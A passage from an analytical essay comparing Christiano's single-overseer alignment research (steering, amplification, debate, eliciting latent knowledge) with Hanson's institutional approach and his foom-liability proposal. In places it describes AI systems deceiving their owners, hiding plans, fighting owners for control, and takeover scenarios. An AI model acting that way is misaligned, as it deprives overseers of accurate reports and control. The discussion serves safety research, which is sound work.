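| How concentrated is the capability? | Spread over many projects | Spread over many firms, industries and nations | Spread over many services, but with few or many owners | Drexler differs on ownership |
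| When? | An economy that doubles every few years within about 20 to 80 years | Possibly within a century with ems, several centuries without them | No date | They differ widely |
| What kind of AI? | Increasingly general systems, with useful weaker versions first | Ems, or many pieces of mostly narrow software | Many services, with agents as one kind of product | They differ |

Because the three researchers agree in the top row, Christiano is relevant to the claim that only people who expect a foom study one system. The three still differ in other ways. Hanson expects a longer timetable, which gives him a separate reason to put off technical work, and Drexler has a different picture of advanced AI, which gives him a separate reason to study collections of services.

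### The forecasts in light of later progress

Most of these forecasts date from before 2020, so they are better evidence of what the three believed while developing their research than of what they would predict now. Progress since then has mainly cast doubt on Christiano's four-year test and Hanson's dates.

Around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, Kokotajlo argued that takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. A slow takeoff requires companies to deploy AI systems weaker than superintelligence widely enough, and for long enough, to double world output over four years. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence within a few years and thought output would double in a year or less once it existed, so weaker systems would not have time to produce the four-year doubling first.

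The arithmetic supports him if his timetable is right. Suppose output first doubles within a single year in 2030. It would then have to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If it grew by 3% in both 2026 and 2027, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of 2028 and 2029. If growth were still 3% in 2028, output would have to rise by 83% in 2029.

However, a takeoff can fail the test without any sudden jump in AI. A reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, uses a model in which AI can do everything that people can, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose that human output stays constant and AI output triples every year:

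1. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. Over the next year AI output rises from one to three times human output, so the total rises from two to four.
2. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of human output. The total has therefore grown by a factor of 1.98 since then, and slight growth in human output is enough to complete the four-year doubling.

If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is half of human output. Total output has then grown by only 50% over the previous four years. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, but takeoff is slow in the first and fast in the second. A fast takeoff by this definition would therefore count against Christiano's economic forecast, but it would not show that Yudkowsky was right about an abrupt threshold.

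People also disagree about whether takeoff has begun. About eight years after *Takeoff speeds*, a participant in an online discussion argued that it had not, because world output had not doubled in four years and AI had no discernible effect on it. The participant inferred that if transformative AI were nevertheless close, its arrival would be what Christiano called a fast takeoff. Another participant thought that takeoff had begun in conditions the earlier debate had not anticipated, with AI systems already better than most people in some areas and raising productivity in programming and mathematics, though not generally as capable as humans.

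Kokotajlo doubts that output is the right measure of takeoff. He thinks AI may bring about a point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, well before world growth accelerates. If so, the most important part of a takeoff could be over before anyone could tell from economic statistics which kind it was.

None of this determines how concentrated AI capability will be. If several companies reached superintelligence within months of one another, and world output then doubled in a year without a four-year doubling first, Christiano's forecast would be wrong, but Hanson's claim that no single project would dominate might still be right. Hanson's timing would be very wrong if this happened within a few years and without ems, because he expected superintelligence to take centuries longer.

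## Christiano's problem statements: one overseer and one assistant

Most of the technical problems that Christiano posed between 2014 and 2021 involve one person, or one group acting together, overseeing one AI assistant. He expected many projects to share in AI progress, but this forecast hardly affected how many people or AI systems he included in these problems. It did affect which solutions he would accept, because he wanted safe AI to be almost as cheap and capable as the unsafe AI that competitors might build.

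### The steering problem and approval-directed agents

In 2014 Christiano posed what he called the steering problem. Suppose programmers have software that matches a particular person, Hugh, in abilities such as answering questions and learning from examples. Can they use it to write a program as useful as Hugh would be if he sincerely wanted to help?

Matching Hugh's abilities is not enough. Suppose the programmers want the software to run an academic conference. If they tried to list everything that makes a conference good, they would leave things out. If they had the software imitate successful organisers, it would never do better than those organisers. If they had it maximise the satisfaction that participants report, it would aim for high ratings rather than a good conference.

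The principal here is whoever runs the project, and there is one program. Christiano counts the program as being as useful as Hugh for a task if anyone who relies on Hugh could switch to the program without spending much more time, money or computation. The problem therefore took these resources into account from the start.

Competition was also one of Christiano's reasons for studying the steering problem. He thought people with human-level software could probably build automated companies that maximise growth, and that these could displace ordinary companies if the software were cheaper than human workers. If nobody knew how to build equally effective machines for goals that are harder to define, the growth-maximising companies might shape society. In his announcement, *The steering problem*, he says the problem covers much, but not all, of what most people mean by AI safety. It leaves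 out, for example, the risk that programmers create unwanted goals while building the human-level abilities.

In the same year he proposed what he called an approval-directed agent. An AI system, Arthur, estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The results depend on how Hugh gives ratings. Suppose Arthur puts the chance of a bridge collapsing at 1%, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a short detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate driving onto a collapsing bridge far lower than taking an unnecessary detour.

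Approval-directed agents, like the problem that worried Yudkowsky, involve one AI system and one source of values, but mistakes would be easier to correct than with the permanently fixed values he expected. Arthur, the assistant, would change its design or even accept a different overseer if Hugh, its current overseer, approved. If Hugh gave ratings carelessly, Christiano expected Arthur to act carelessly rather than work against him.

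One reader objected that an exhaustive search would eventually find an action whose description manipulated Hugh into approving it. The reply was that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the actions. According to Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Hugh can become such an overseer by consulting Arthur while rating Arthur's actions. A weak overseer who thinks for a long time can supervise a slightly smarter agent, which can then help supervise one that is slightly smarter still.

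### AI built with existing methods

In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that can reproduce human behaviour and that people build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that people would build it. He expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. This works for games, which have scores, but he knew of no way to turn a person's wishes into a score.

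The technical problem is still how to make one system serve its owner, but competitors are central to Christiano's argument that the problem is urgent. If everyone agreed to deploy only weakened AI systems that people could control, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and Christiano thought that even a few defectors might quickly overtake the majority. He compared the situation to the one nuclear weapons create. He thought people could probably handle it, but that the remaining risk was too high, especially if AI development was fragmented or progress was surprisingly fast.

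### How amplification works

Two years later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a way to train an assistant on tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided. Its first test was a puzzle much like this one. There are 64 numbered seats, and a rule determines where the person in each seat moves next. Where will the person in seat 5 be after 40 moves?

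1. The overseer splits the question into two halves of 20 moves.
2. One copy of the assistant works out where the person will be after the first 20 moves. Suppose it answers seat 31.
3. Another copy works out where someone starting in seat 31 will be after 20 moves. Suppose it answers seat 12.
4. The overseer combines the answers and concludes that 40 moves lead from seat 5 to seat 12.
5. The developers train the assistant to answer "seat 12" directly when someone asks the original question.

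The assistant's first answers are random, so the process has to start with questions that the overseer can answer alone, such as where two or three moves lead. Once the assistant has learned these, its copies can help with questions about four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and so on. The overseer only needs to know how to look up one move, split a question and combine the answers, so nobody has to supply a correct answer for 40 moves.

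Ideally, the assistant ends up approximating a very large team of copies of the overseer. If each member passes smaller questions to two others, a team with ten levels has 1,023 members. The assistant doesn't need to follow the team's steps internally, and it may find a shortcut that no member of the imaginary team would use.

For real questions, the overseer also contributes values. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. An overseer could ask some copies of the assistant to compare costs, others to estimate how many people would use each design, and others to look for risks. Somebody must then decide how much shorter journeys are worth compared with years of construction noise. They hope the assistant learns to make these judgements as the overseer would while it learns to analyse transport. The alternative is to write down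 a goal first and then train a capable system to pursue it.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five kinds of puzzle:

- finding where repeated moves lead;
- working out the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions;
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern;
- finding the distance between two points in a network;
- finding which group of connected points a given point belongs to.

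A simple program played the overseer because it could split each puzzle reliably. The researchers still tried to consult it as little as possible, so they trained a second model to imitate how it split questions and combined answers. Together, that model and the assistant generated the assistant's training data.

Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on correct answers. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification called the question-splitting program 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle.

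The experiment shows that an assistant can learn steadily from a changing target that its own earlier answers help to produce. This was not obvious beforehand, since errors could have built up from one round to the next. But the researchers acknowledged that the experiment gave no evidence on whether people can split up real questions, or whether a model could learn their messier way of doing so. The puzzles also involved no value judgements, so the experiment could not test whether an assistant would learn a person's values along with the skill.

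### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a related method with two AI agents and a human judge. Each agent states an answer, then the two take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent made the most true and useful statements, and each agent tries to win. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The researchers said only experiments could settle whether this holds in any particular setting.

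They illustrate the idea with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, and the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. One agent, Alice, states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the part he disputes, and after 20 splits they disagree about one number. The judge checks that number, so settling the question takes one check and some addition instead of about a million checks.

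Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems in the class NP. If both agents play perfectly, debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, since real agents will not play perfectly.

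They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and then revealed pixels one at a time to a third program, the judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With six pixels that the debaters chose, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

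Later research has mostly tested debate rather than amplification. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the two methods as closely related, because debaters narrow a question down to one claim that a person can check, much as an overseer splits it into manageable parts. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras found that the original argument for debate relied on an honest debater who might need to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. They designed versions of debate in which honesty can win with a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent with exponentially more computation.

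Early debate experiments had conflicting results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not help judges answer questions about short stories that they had too little time to read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used the same set of questions and found that debate did help. Its judges could not read the story at all, but they could question the debaters and continue until they felt ready to decide. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained language models to win debates and found that this training made judges more accurate.

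These results support debate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, but they are weaker evidence about debaters who reason better than the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed hiding information from the judge as a substitute for superior reasoning, because in 2018 few AI systems were better than people at the tasks that mattered.

### Eliciting latent knowledge, and Christiano's later work

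In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. Its first major report, at the end of that year, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. The system may know that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners want to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from what the system knows.

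Two different reporters could do equally well during training. One translates the system's knowledge into an answer, and the other works out what a person looking at the camera footage would believe. They give different answers only when the footage misleads people, which is when the owners most need the truth. The owners count as one principal because they all want the diamond to be safe. The problem includes one AI system with a reporter attached, and no competitors.

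Around the same time, Christiano discussed the wider risks with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He defined an aligned AI system as one that is trying to do what you want, a relation between one principal and one system. But he imagined a world of 10 billion humans and 100 billion human-level AI systems, with AI running most of the militaries that matter. His default picture of failure was that people gradually lose track of what is happening, like a rich person whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything.

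By late 2022 Christiano was describing how people might supervise an AI system that makes plans, with a second AI system helping them evaluate the plans. Both would be parts of one model trained on the same data. His own research concerned cases where the planner understood something that the evaluator did not use in its answers, which is again the problem of latent knowledge. Another AI safety researcher objected that a well-behaved planner could become part of a larger system of models and tools that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that the usual techniques, such as training on human feedback, would not help with that. But he replied that people would judge plans partly by their effect on later alignment, so the researcher still had to explain why those judgements would fail.

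In a talk the following February, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) turned to the scenarios that make alignment important. ARC had also begun testing whether language models could acquire resources and copy themselves, and the team running those tests later became a separate organisation, METR. In April 2024 the US government appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, to design and run tests of advanced models.

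Christiano's framing of one overseer and one assistant changed little up to 2023, but he emphasised different difficulties over time. In 2014 he asked what an assistant should aim at, and in 2018 how an overseer could judge work too hard for one person. From 2021 he mainly asked how an overseer could learn what a model knows. His government post is only weak evidence of a further change, because testing models from many companies is a different job from stating the alignment problem.

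### What is single in these set-ups

The first section separated three meanings of "single". Christiano's set-ups keep the first of them throughout, but not the other two.

| Set-up | One principal? | One AI system? | No competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering problem (2014) | Yes, the user | Yes | No. Automated companies could displace others. |
| Approval-directed agents (2014) | Yes, the overseer | Yes | None appear. |
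| Prosaic AGI (2016) | Yes, the owner | Yes | No. People who drop controls could overtake the rest. |
| Amplification (2018) | Yes, the overseer | No, many copies of one assistant | None appear. |
| Debate (2018) | Yes, the judge | No, two opposing agents | No. Safe AI has to compete with unsafe AI. |
| Latent knowledge (2021) | Yes, the owners | Yes, with a reporter attached | None appear. |

The extra systems in amplification and debate don't introduce the difficulties of a world with many AI owners. Christiano and colleagues compare the copies of an assistant to a team of people, with the advantage that nobody has to manage the copies' "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". The two debaters have opposing aims, but the trainer sets up the contest so that one judge gets better answers. After training, a single agent can answer without a debate. By contrast, competing banks that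 run trading programs on the same stock exchange have no common judge, and none of them set up the contest.

A belief in foom would give a researcher a reason to leave out both competitors and the ways powerful AI systems affect one another. Christiano thought foom unlikely, and he took competitors into account in his reasons for the research, but his technical work left out how AI systems with different owners affect one another. That omission is hard to explain by takeoff beliefs. In a talk he gave while at OpenAI, he said he was concerned with the first handover from humans to AI systems, rather than later ones between AI systems. His reasons for this choice matter more to the comparison, and they come after Hanson's alternative.

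### The requirement to compete with unsafe AI

In February 2017 Christiano set out three requirements for a method of aligning AI. It should be secure, meaning it works even in the least convenient circumstances. It should be scalable, meaning it keeps working as the underlying AI becomes more powerful. And it should be competitive, meaning the aligned AI is about as efficient and capable as the best AI people could build by any means.

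He made the last demand more exact by requiring alignment's share of resources to fall towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. For example, if spending on an AI system rose from $1 billion to $100 billion while the cost of alignment rose from $100 million to $1 billion, alignment's share would fall from 10% to 1%. To apply the standard, he keeps a few specific, possibly unsafe training methods in mind and looks for safe variants that perform almost as well.

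The forecast of many competing developers gives a strong reason for this demand. Suppose that half of the economy uses unaligned AI and doubles in size every year, while the other half uses aligned AI and grows by 80% a year. The aligned share of the economy falls to about 26% after ten years and about 11% after 20. A loss of output that does not slow growth is much less serious. If aligned AI always produced 10% less than unaligned AI but grew equally fast, its share would stay at about 47%.

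A project that has already overtaken the world does not have this problem, because it could give up half of its possible growth for safety and nobody would overtake it. Until then, someone who expects a foom also has to worry about how much safety measures slow a project down, because a careful team might lose the race to a careless one. A person can therefore care about competitiveness without expecting a distributed takeoff. In a distributed takeoff, however, the competitive pressure has no natural end. Christiano argued that no one can safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone, and that without a competitive method countries would need to coordinate, which is hard even within one country. He accepted that society would sacrifice something for safety, and wanted research to make that sacrifice as small as possible.

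His other reason for a strict standard is that it protects researchers from being too optimistic. They can fairly easily recognise a method that adds almost no overhead, but they find it very hard to estimate how much worse an uncompetitive method will be. One commenter doubted that the demands were necessary, since people could spend years trying to meet them when a less perfect method would have been good enough. Christiano replied that if the demands are impossible to meet, understanding why would help people choose a weaker standard and prepare for the consequences.

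Competitiveness also explains how a researcher can expect many developers to build AI and still study one assistant. If a safe assistant costs no more than an unsafe one, each developer has little reason to choose the unsafe one, even without a treaty. The researcher can then represent the other developers by a single number, the extra cost of safety.

This works for the risk that companies will abandon safe AI to keep up with their competitors, but not for conflicts between the owners of safe AI. Two countries could each have cheap, capable and obedient AI systems and still fight a war. Christiano told Filan that AI might speed up history so much that a nuclear war otherwise hundreds of years away would happen within a couple of years. He said people could reasonably count that as a risk from AI, just as they could blame today's risk of nuclear war on the Industrial Revolution. But he saw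 it mostly as a problem for the later civilisation, largely run by AI systems, to deal with.

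## Hanson's alternative: controlling AI through law, markets and organisations

Christiano mostly left conflicts between the owners of safe AI for a later civilisation to resolve. Hanson starts with these conflicts and asks how people, firms and machines with different aims can live together without robbing or killing one another. He expects existing institutions to provide most of the answer.

### The control problem without foom

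In 2015 Hanson asked the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI safety, to pay for a study of AI as ordinary software. In the proposal, *AI as Software Broad Analysis*, he argued that solutions to AI risk should depend on context, so people who want to reduce that risk should learn more about how AI will develop and affect society.

He gave his own account of that context in *An Outside View of AI Control*, after readers complained that he had ignored worries about AI that didn't depend on foom. He imagines that software does almost all jobs, nobody ever makes ems, innovation is about as evenly spread as it is today, and production matters much more than war. He then takes an "outside view", predicting future control problems from similar past problems. Because he assumes a mostly peaceful world, his argument cannot show that AI would leave the world peaceful.

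Hanson expects most software to have narrow tasks. A human worker does a job and also thinks about how to do it better, what to do next and how to divide the work. Hanson calls this second kind of thinking "meta-tasks" and expects people to give it to separate software. The owner of a program that only checks invoices has to worry that it will check them badly or that a criminal will take control of it, but not that it will check them too well, even if nobody understands how it works. Hanson makes an exception for weapons. He thinks the risk that worries alignment researchers, very capable systems pursuing badly defined goals, mostly arises in wide-ranging work such as investment, management, law and government, so people could concentrate their control efforts there.

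But software given a narrow task may still have broad abilities. Companies already use the same language model to answer customers, write software and summarise contracts. If the invoice checker could also write programs and send emails, it might do harm well outside its job. Hanson's argument is strongest for software that can do only its task.

Hanson also expects the people closest to a failure to suffer most of the harm. Customers who let an AI system choose their dates may have bad dates, and investors may lose money in firms that let AI make the main decisions, so both have a reason to prevent such failures. This reasoning works less well for his third example, in which citizens let AI tell the police whom to jail. A citizen who voted against the system could still go to jail because of it. Hanson accepts that "local" harm will slowly spread as people coordinate over larger areas, but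 considers this only a modest reason for outsiders to worry.

### What people learned from controlling organisations

Hanson compares AI systems with firms and governments, which are stronger than any individual, though law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. In 2017 he added a historical argument about how people developed these checks.

Humans first lived in small bands, and later had to learn to live with rulers, markets, firms, religions and government agencies. Some of these organisations drifted out of control, appearing useful while working mainly to preserve themselves. Hanson says people learned to control them mostly by watching real ones go wrong. Someone who worked on controlling complex government agencies a thousand years ago would have achieved little, and it was not too late to start once such agencies existed. Late changes are harder because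 designs become entrenched, but people will make them if control is important enough.

The history supports waiting only if people survive the early failures with enough power to correct them. Organisations also consist of people who can refuse an order, resign or report a crime, which is a safeguard that AI may lack. For example, a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If software did their work, this check would disappear unless somebody designed a replacement.

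### Saving money and improving institutions

Hanson suggests two alternatives to studying AI control now. People could save their money and spend it on the problem later, when they know more. Or they could improve the ability of general institutions to coordinate more people and cope with whatever problems arise later.

Hanson's advice to save depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. At 5% interest, $1 million grows to about $11.5 million in 50 years, but to only $1.6 million in ten. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson explained why he expected AI built as ordinary software to take a long time. He had asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration, which implies two to four centuries in total. Someone who rejected foom but expected human-level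 AI within ten years would have much less reason to save.

His example of a better institution is futarchy, in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets estimate whether each proposed policy would raise it. A policy becomes law when the markets clearly predict an increase.

No government had tried futarchy when Hanson described it. As evidence for betting markets in general, he says they consistently beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Such bets are easy to settle because the company eventually learns its actual sales, but bets on human extinction are much harder to settle because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

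### Making AI owners pay for near misses

Although Hanson considered foom unlikely, he proposed a policy to guard against it in *Foom Liability*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He looked for rules that would help a lot if the risk were high and do little harm if it were low. He reasoned that a foom can kill everyone only if many things go wrong together, so there should be many near misses for every such disaster. For example, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would try to avoid them, which would also make the disaster less likely.

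Hanson proposes strict liability, which means that owners pay for harm even if they were careful. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way, because courts find it hard to judge how much care is enough. Owners would also have to carry insurance, and their damages would increase with the closeness of the miss:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

Here *D* is the damages, *H* is the harm to victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, with *M* above 0 and *F* above 1. *N* is how many of the following eight conditions contributed to the harm:

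- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from people other than its owners.

Suppose that *M* is $10 million, *F* is 2 and an AI system does $40 million of harm. The owner owes $50 million if none of the conditions contributed, $400 million if three did, and $12.8 billion if all eight did. Because *M* is above zero, an incident that does almost no harm can still be expensive, costing the owner about $320 million in this example if five conditions contributed.

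Yudkowsky said the policy might help if governments enforced it worldwide. In a LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability*, one commentator describes first seeing it as a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, then coming to prefer it to any likely pause or ban. The commentator wanted the most ambitious AI companies to insure themselves against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposed a related change to the law that would let people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

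One reader objected on LessWrong that liability covers harms, not risks, and that nobody can sue after human extinction. Another replied that Hanson had designed his rule around near misses for this reason. Hanson's plan still needs somebody to notice them. Courts can punish an owner whose system tries to deceive people and fails, but if the deception succeeds, there may be no lawsuit until it is too late.

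Hanson's rule would give each owner a financial reason to work out how to control their own system. Hanson does not say how, so the research on one system and its owner would still be needed, but the owners would be responsible for it.

### Law instead of shared values

Hanson had argued against the focus on AI systems' values long before this. In *Prefer Law to Values* (dated 10 October 2009 in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*), he reported that when he asked his students what kind of robots they would want, most chose weak ones with low status and no independent values. At a workshop after a conference on the future of AI, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots should have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups.

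Hanson asked readers to imagine that they had to move to another country. They would want cheap goods, customers for their skills and protection from theft and violence. They wouldn't look for a country whose people were weak and stupid, or choose one by reading surveys of people's values. He thinks people should want similar things from robots. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be able and law-abiding trading partners. Later, people will be more like retirees choosing a country. They will have little to sell, so they will mainly need their neighbours to respect their property.

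The philosopher David Chalmers warned that powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that differing values can even reduce conflict. For example, if rich robots like mountain views, they won't outbid people who want to live by the sea. He thought people worried too much about values, though he did not claim that robots were harmless or that their values made no difference. He considered it more important that people and robots live and work together, so that alliances include both, and that robots keep peace among themselves through the same institutions they use with people.

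*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are*, a LessWrong post, objects that Hanson misunderstands what alignment researchers mean by shared values. Two people who each care about their own pleasure have similar values, but neither has a reason to help the other. The researchers want an AI system that also cares about people's pleasure. A person with such a system would in principle do far better than one who had to trade for everything.

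Hanson's retirees could buy only what their savings would cover. However, his approach requires less, because laws can influence someone who does not care about them. A would-be thief may leave a shop alone to stay out of prison. Laws would influence an AI system this way only if people, or other AI systems working with them, could punish it.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson had already set out the basic economics of *The Age of Em* (2016) in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he called ems "uploads".

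Suppose an em is a contract lawyer, and an investor offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy will have to repay the cost of its hardware from its wages. If the lawyer thinks the copy's life would still be worth living, she may agree. If even a few lawyers agree, they will keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many other lawyers will lose their work, and a large share of contract lawyers may be copies of one person.

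Total wealth would rise in the meantime. Hanson argued that humans could grow richer without working if they owned shares in the firms that lent money to ems, but people who relied on their wages could lose out. If politicians had to respond, he would rather they taxed ems and compensated the people who lost out than banned ems.

In 1998 Hanson developed a growth model that covered both ems and AI. The abstract of a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes how expensive computers at first do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

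Ems avoid part of the alignment problem because each copy starts with the values of the person whose brain was scanned. But Hanson expected competition to change the values of the em population. Ems willing to work for low wages and make profitable copies would multiply, while those who disliked copying themselves would become a small minority. This could happen even if every copy were perfectly accurate. The cause would therefore lie in the economy, and studying a single em would reveal little about it.

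### Whether law would protect people

The strongest objection to Hanson's approach is that AI systems far more capable than people might have no reason to respect people's property or lives. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 1998, when he told Hanson that the economy in his growth model would probably end in the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind. He cited Mark Gubrud's argument that automated weapons production would pressure evenly matched rivals to strike first. Hanson (1998) replied that technology was changing much faster than a thousand years earlier, yet wars were not clearly worse. He added that even if Gubrud was right, a forecast of war would not contradict his own forecasts of growth, wages and population.

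That exchange left open whether law would protect people. Hanson argues that it may, because AI systems will need law to keep the peace among themselves. In 1994 he gave the example of short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight. They don't, partly because blond people might be next and nobody knows where the killing would end. In 2017 he argued that if law protects software from theft by other software, it may protect humans as well. But he claimed only that people could hope to be "at least modestly protected in the short run".

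Hanson's approach works if AI systems cannot easily single out humans, but people have often excluded others from laws that they kept among themselves. For example, European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from Native Americans. Hanson noted in 1994 that violence is more common between groups that live apart, which is one reason he wanted humans and ems (computer emulations of human brains) to live and work together.

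His own forecast makes this difficult. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he estimated that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. An em that waited a day for a human's answer would experience the wait as about 2.7 years. In 1994 he already expected ems to form communities that settled on faster speeds. Ordinary people could live in the same cities and still have very little to do with them.

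Hanson suggests that humans will need fast allies to protect them, either ems or advanced software. Software that reliably protects one person's interests is an AI system with one principal, so this part of his plan depends on some solution to the problem that Christiano studied. Hanson expects people to get that solution mostly by copying the methods that advanced software discovers for controlling other software, but people would still need a way to tell whether those methods worked for them.

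### When Hanson formed these views

Much of Hanson's institutional approach is older than his best-known debate with Yudkowsky about foom, which took place in 2008. This suggests that he may not have turned to institutions because he rejected foom.

| Year | Work |
|---|---|
| 1994 | *If Uploads Come First* describes an economy of ems and recommends keeping peace through shared institutions. |
| 1998 | Hanson announces his growth model and disputes Yudkowsky's argument for explosive growth. |
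| 2000 | He makes his paper on futarchy public. |
| 2008 | He debates foom with Yudkowsky. |
| 2009 | *Prefer Law to Values* applies his views on law to robots. |
| 2016 | *The Age of Em* appears. |
| 2017 | *An Outside View of AI Control* sets out the control problem without foom. |
| 2023 | He proposes foom liability. |

Hanson's interest in betting markets did not begin with AI either. According to *Idea Futures Publications*, a list on his website, other people had built an online version of his markets by 1995. Futarchy applied betting markets to government in general.

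Hanson was already arguing against foom in 1998, four years after *If Uploads Come First* and well before the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky had argued that computers doing research could double computer speeds in two years, then one year, then six months, and so on without limit. In a September 1998 email list post, preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Hanson replied that doubling the number of hardware researchers would probably not halve the time the next doubling of speed took. In an earlier message, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted, he said that AI progress seemed to need many small insights.

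His views on AI may have had some influence despite that gap. Nine years of AI research had given him the impression by 1994 that designing an intelligent machine from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people would ever attempt. If so, copying human brains might work first, which is why he studied ems. But believing that AI is hard to design is different from believing that no single project will overtake the world. He also thought that ems would bring a "sharp transition", and that delaying them might make it more sudden, so an expectation of gradual change was not why he turned to institutions.

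Hanson's economic way of thinking may explain both his interest in institutions and his doubts about foom. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in a 1998 parody of the Bible, where each thinker, including himself, understands the coming transformation through his own profession. Hanson the economist expects a rapid but knowable change, while Yudkowsky the "cognitive engineer" considers intelligence the source of all power. The parody is only weak evidence. Hanson probably could have studied the design of AI systems instead of institutions, since according to his academic home page he had worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA.

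Hanson's rejection of foom may nevertheless have kept him focused on institutions. He wrote in 2017 that, outside a foom scenario, control failures threaten to cause local losses, and he argued from this that early work on AI control should not be an urgent priority. He had been studying institutions for more than 20 years by then, but a strong belief in foom would have given him a reason to study the first system's design as well.

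## Why Christiano kept the single assistant: his reasons and the replies

Hanson's robots and firms need law because they have different owners and aims. Christiano expected a world with that variety too, and between 2015 and 2021 he explained several times why he still studied one assistant and one overseer. Most of his reasons concern what researchers can usefully do in advance and what people could later do with the help of AI they can trust.

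### Technical and social solutions

In 2015 Christiano divided solutions to the problem of controlling AI into technical and social ones. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* describes a technical solution as a way to build AI that is both efficient and safe. Efficiency is roughly what he later called competitiveness. A safe system works towards what its user would want, so the user keeps control of most of any money it earns.

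If unsafe AI is more efficient than safe AI, people need a social solution to stop one another from using it. Christiano gives these examples:

- AI researchers agree to develop and share safe systems in preference to unsafe ones.
- Governments restrict unsafe AI or seize the resources it controls.
- One careful project gets so far ahead of its rivals that it can afford to use safe but inefficient AI.

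Christiano thought society had a good chance of coping if unsafe AI were 10% more efficient, but probably not if it were ten times as efficient. He estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by 30 to 1,000 every decade. If those investments started with 0.1% of the world's resources, they would have about 3% after ten years on the low estimate and about half on the high one.

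In a postscript on foom, Christiano considered AI that goes from unimportant to radically superhuman within days or weeks. Its developers might take over the world before anyone caught up, which would make a social solution easy. The technical solution could then be much worse and still suffice. If safe AI were ten times less efficient, the project might need ten weeks instead of one to take over, a delay that would matter only if a competitor was close behind. Christiano thought people who expected such a fast takeoff should care most about raising the efficiency of safe AI from 0.001% to 10% of the best available. He himself saw more value in raising it from 10% to 90%.

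This is nearly the opposite of the takeoff explanation. Christiano's forecast led him to hold a safe assistant to a higher standard, and gave him no reason to study something else. He did think takeoff beliefs affected research, and said that people who expected a foom were probably working on somewhat different safety problems.

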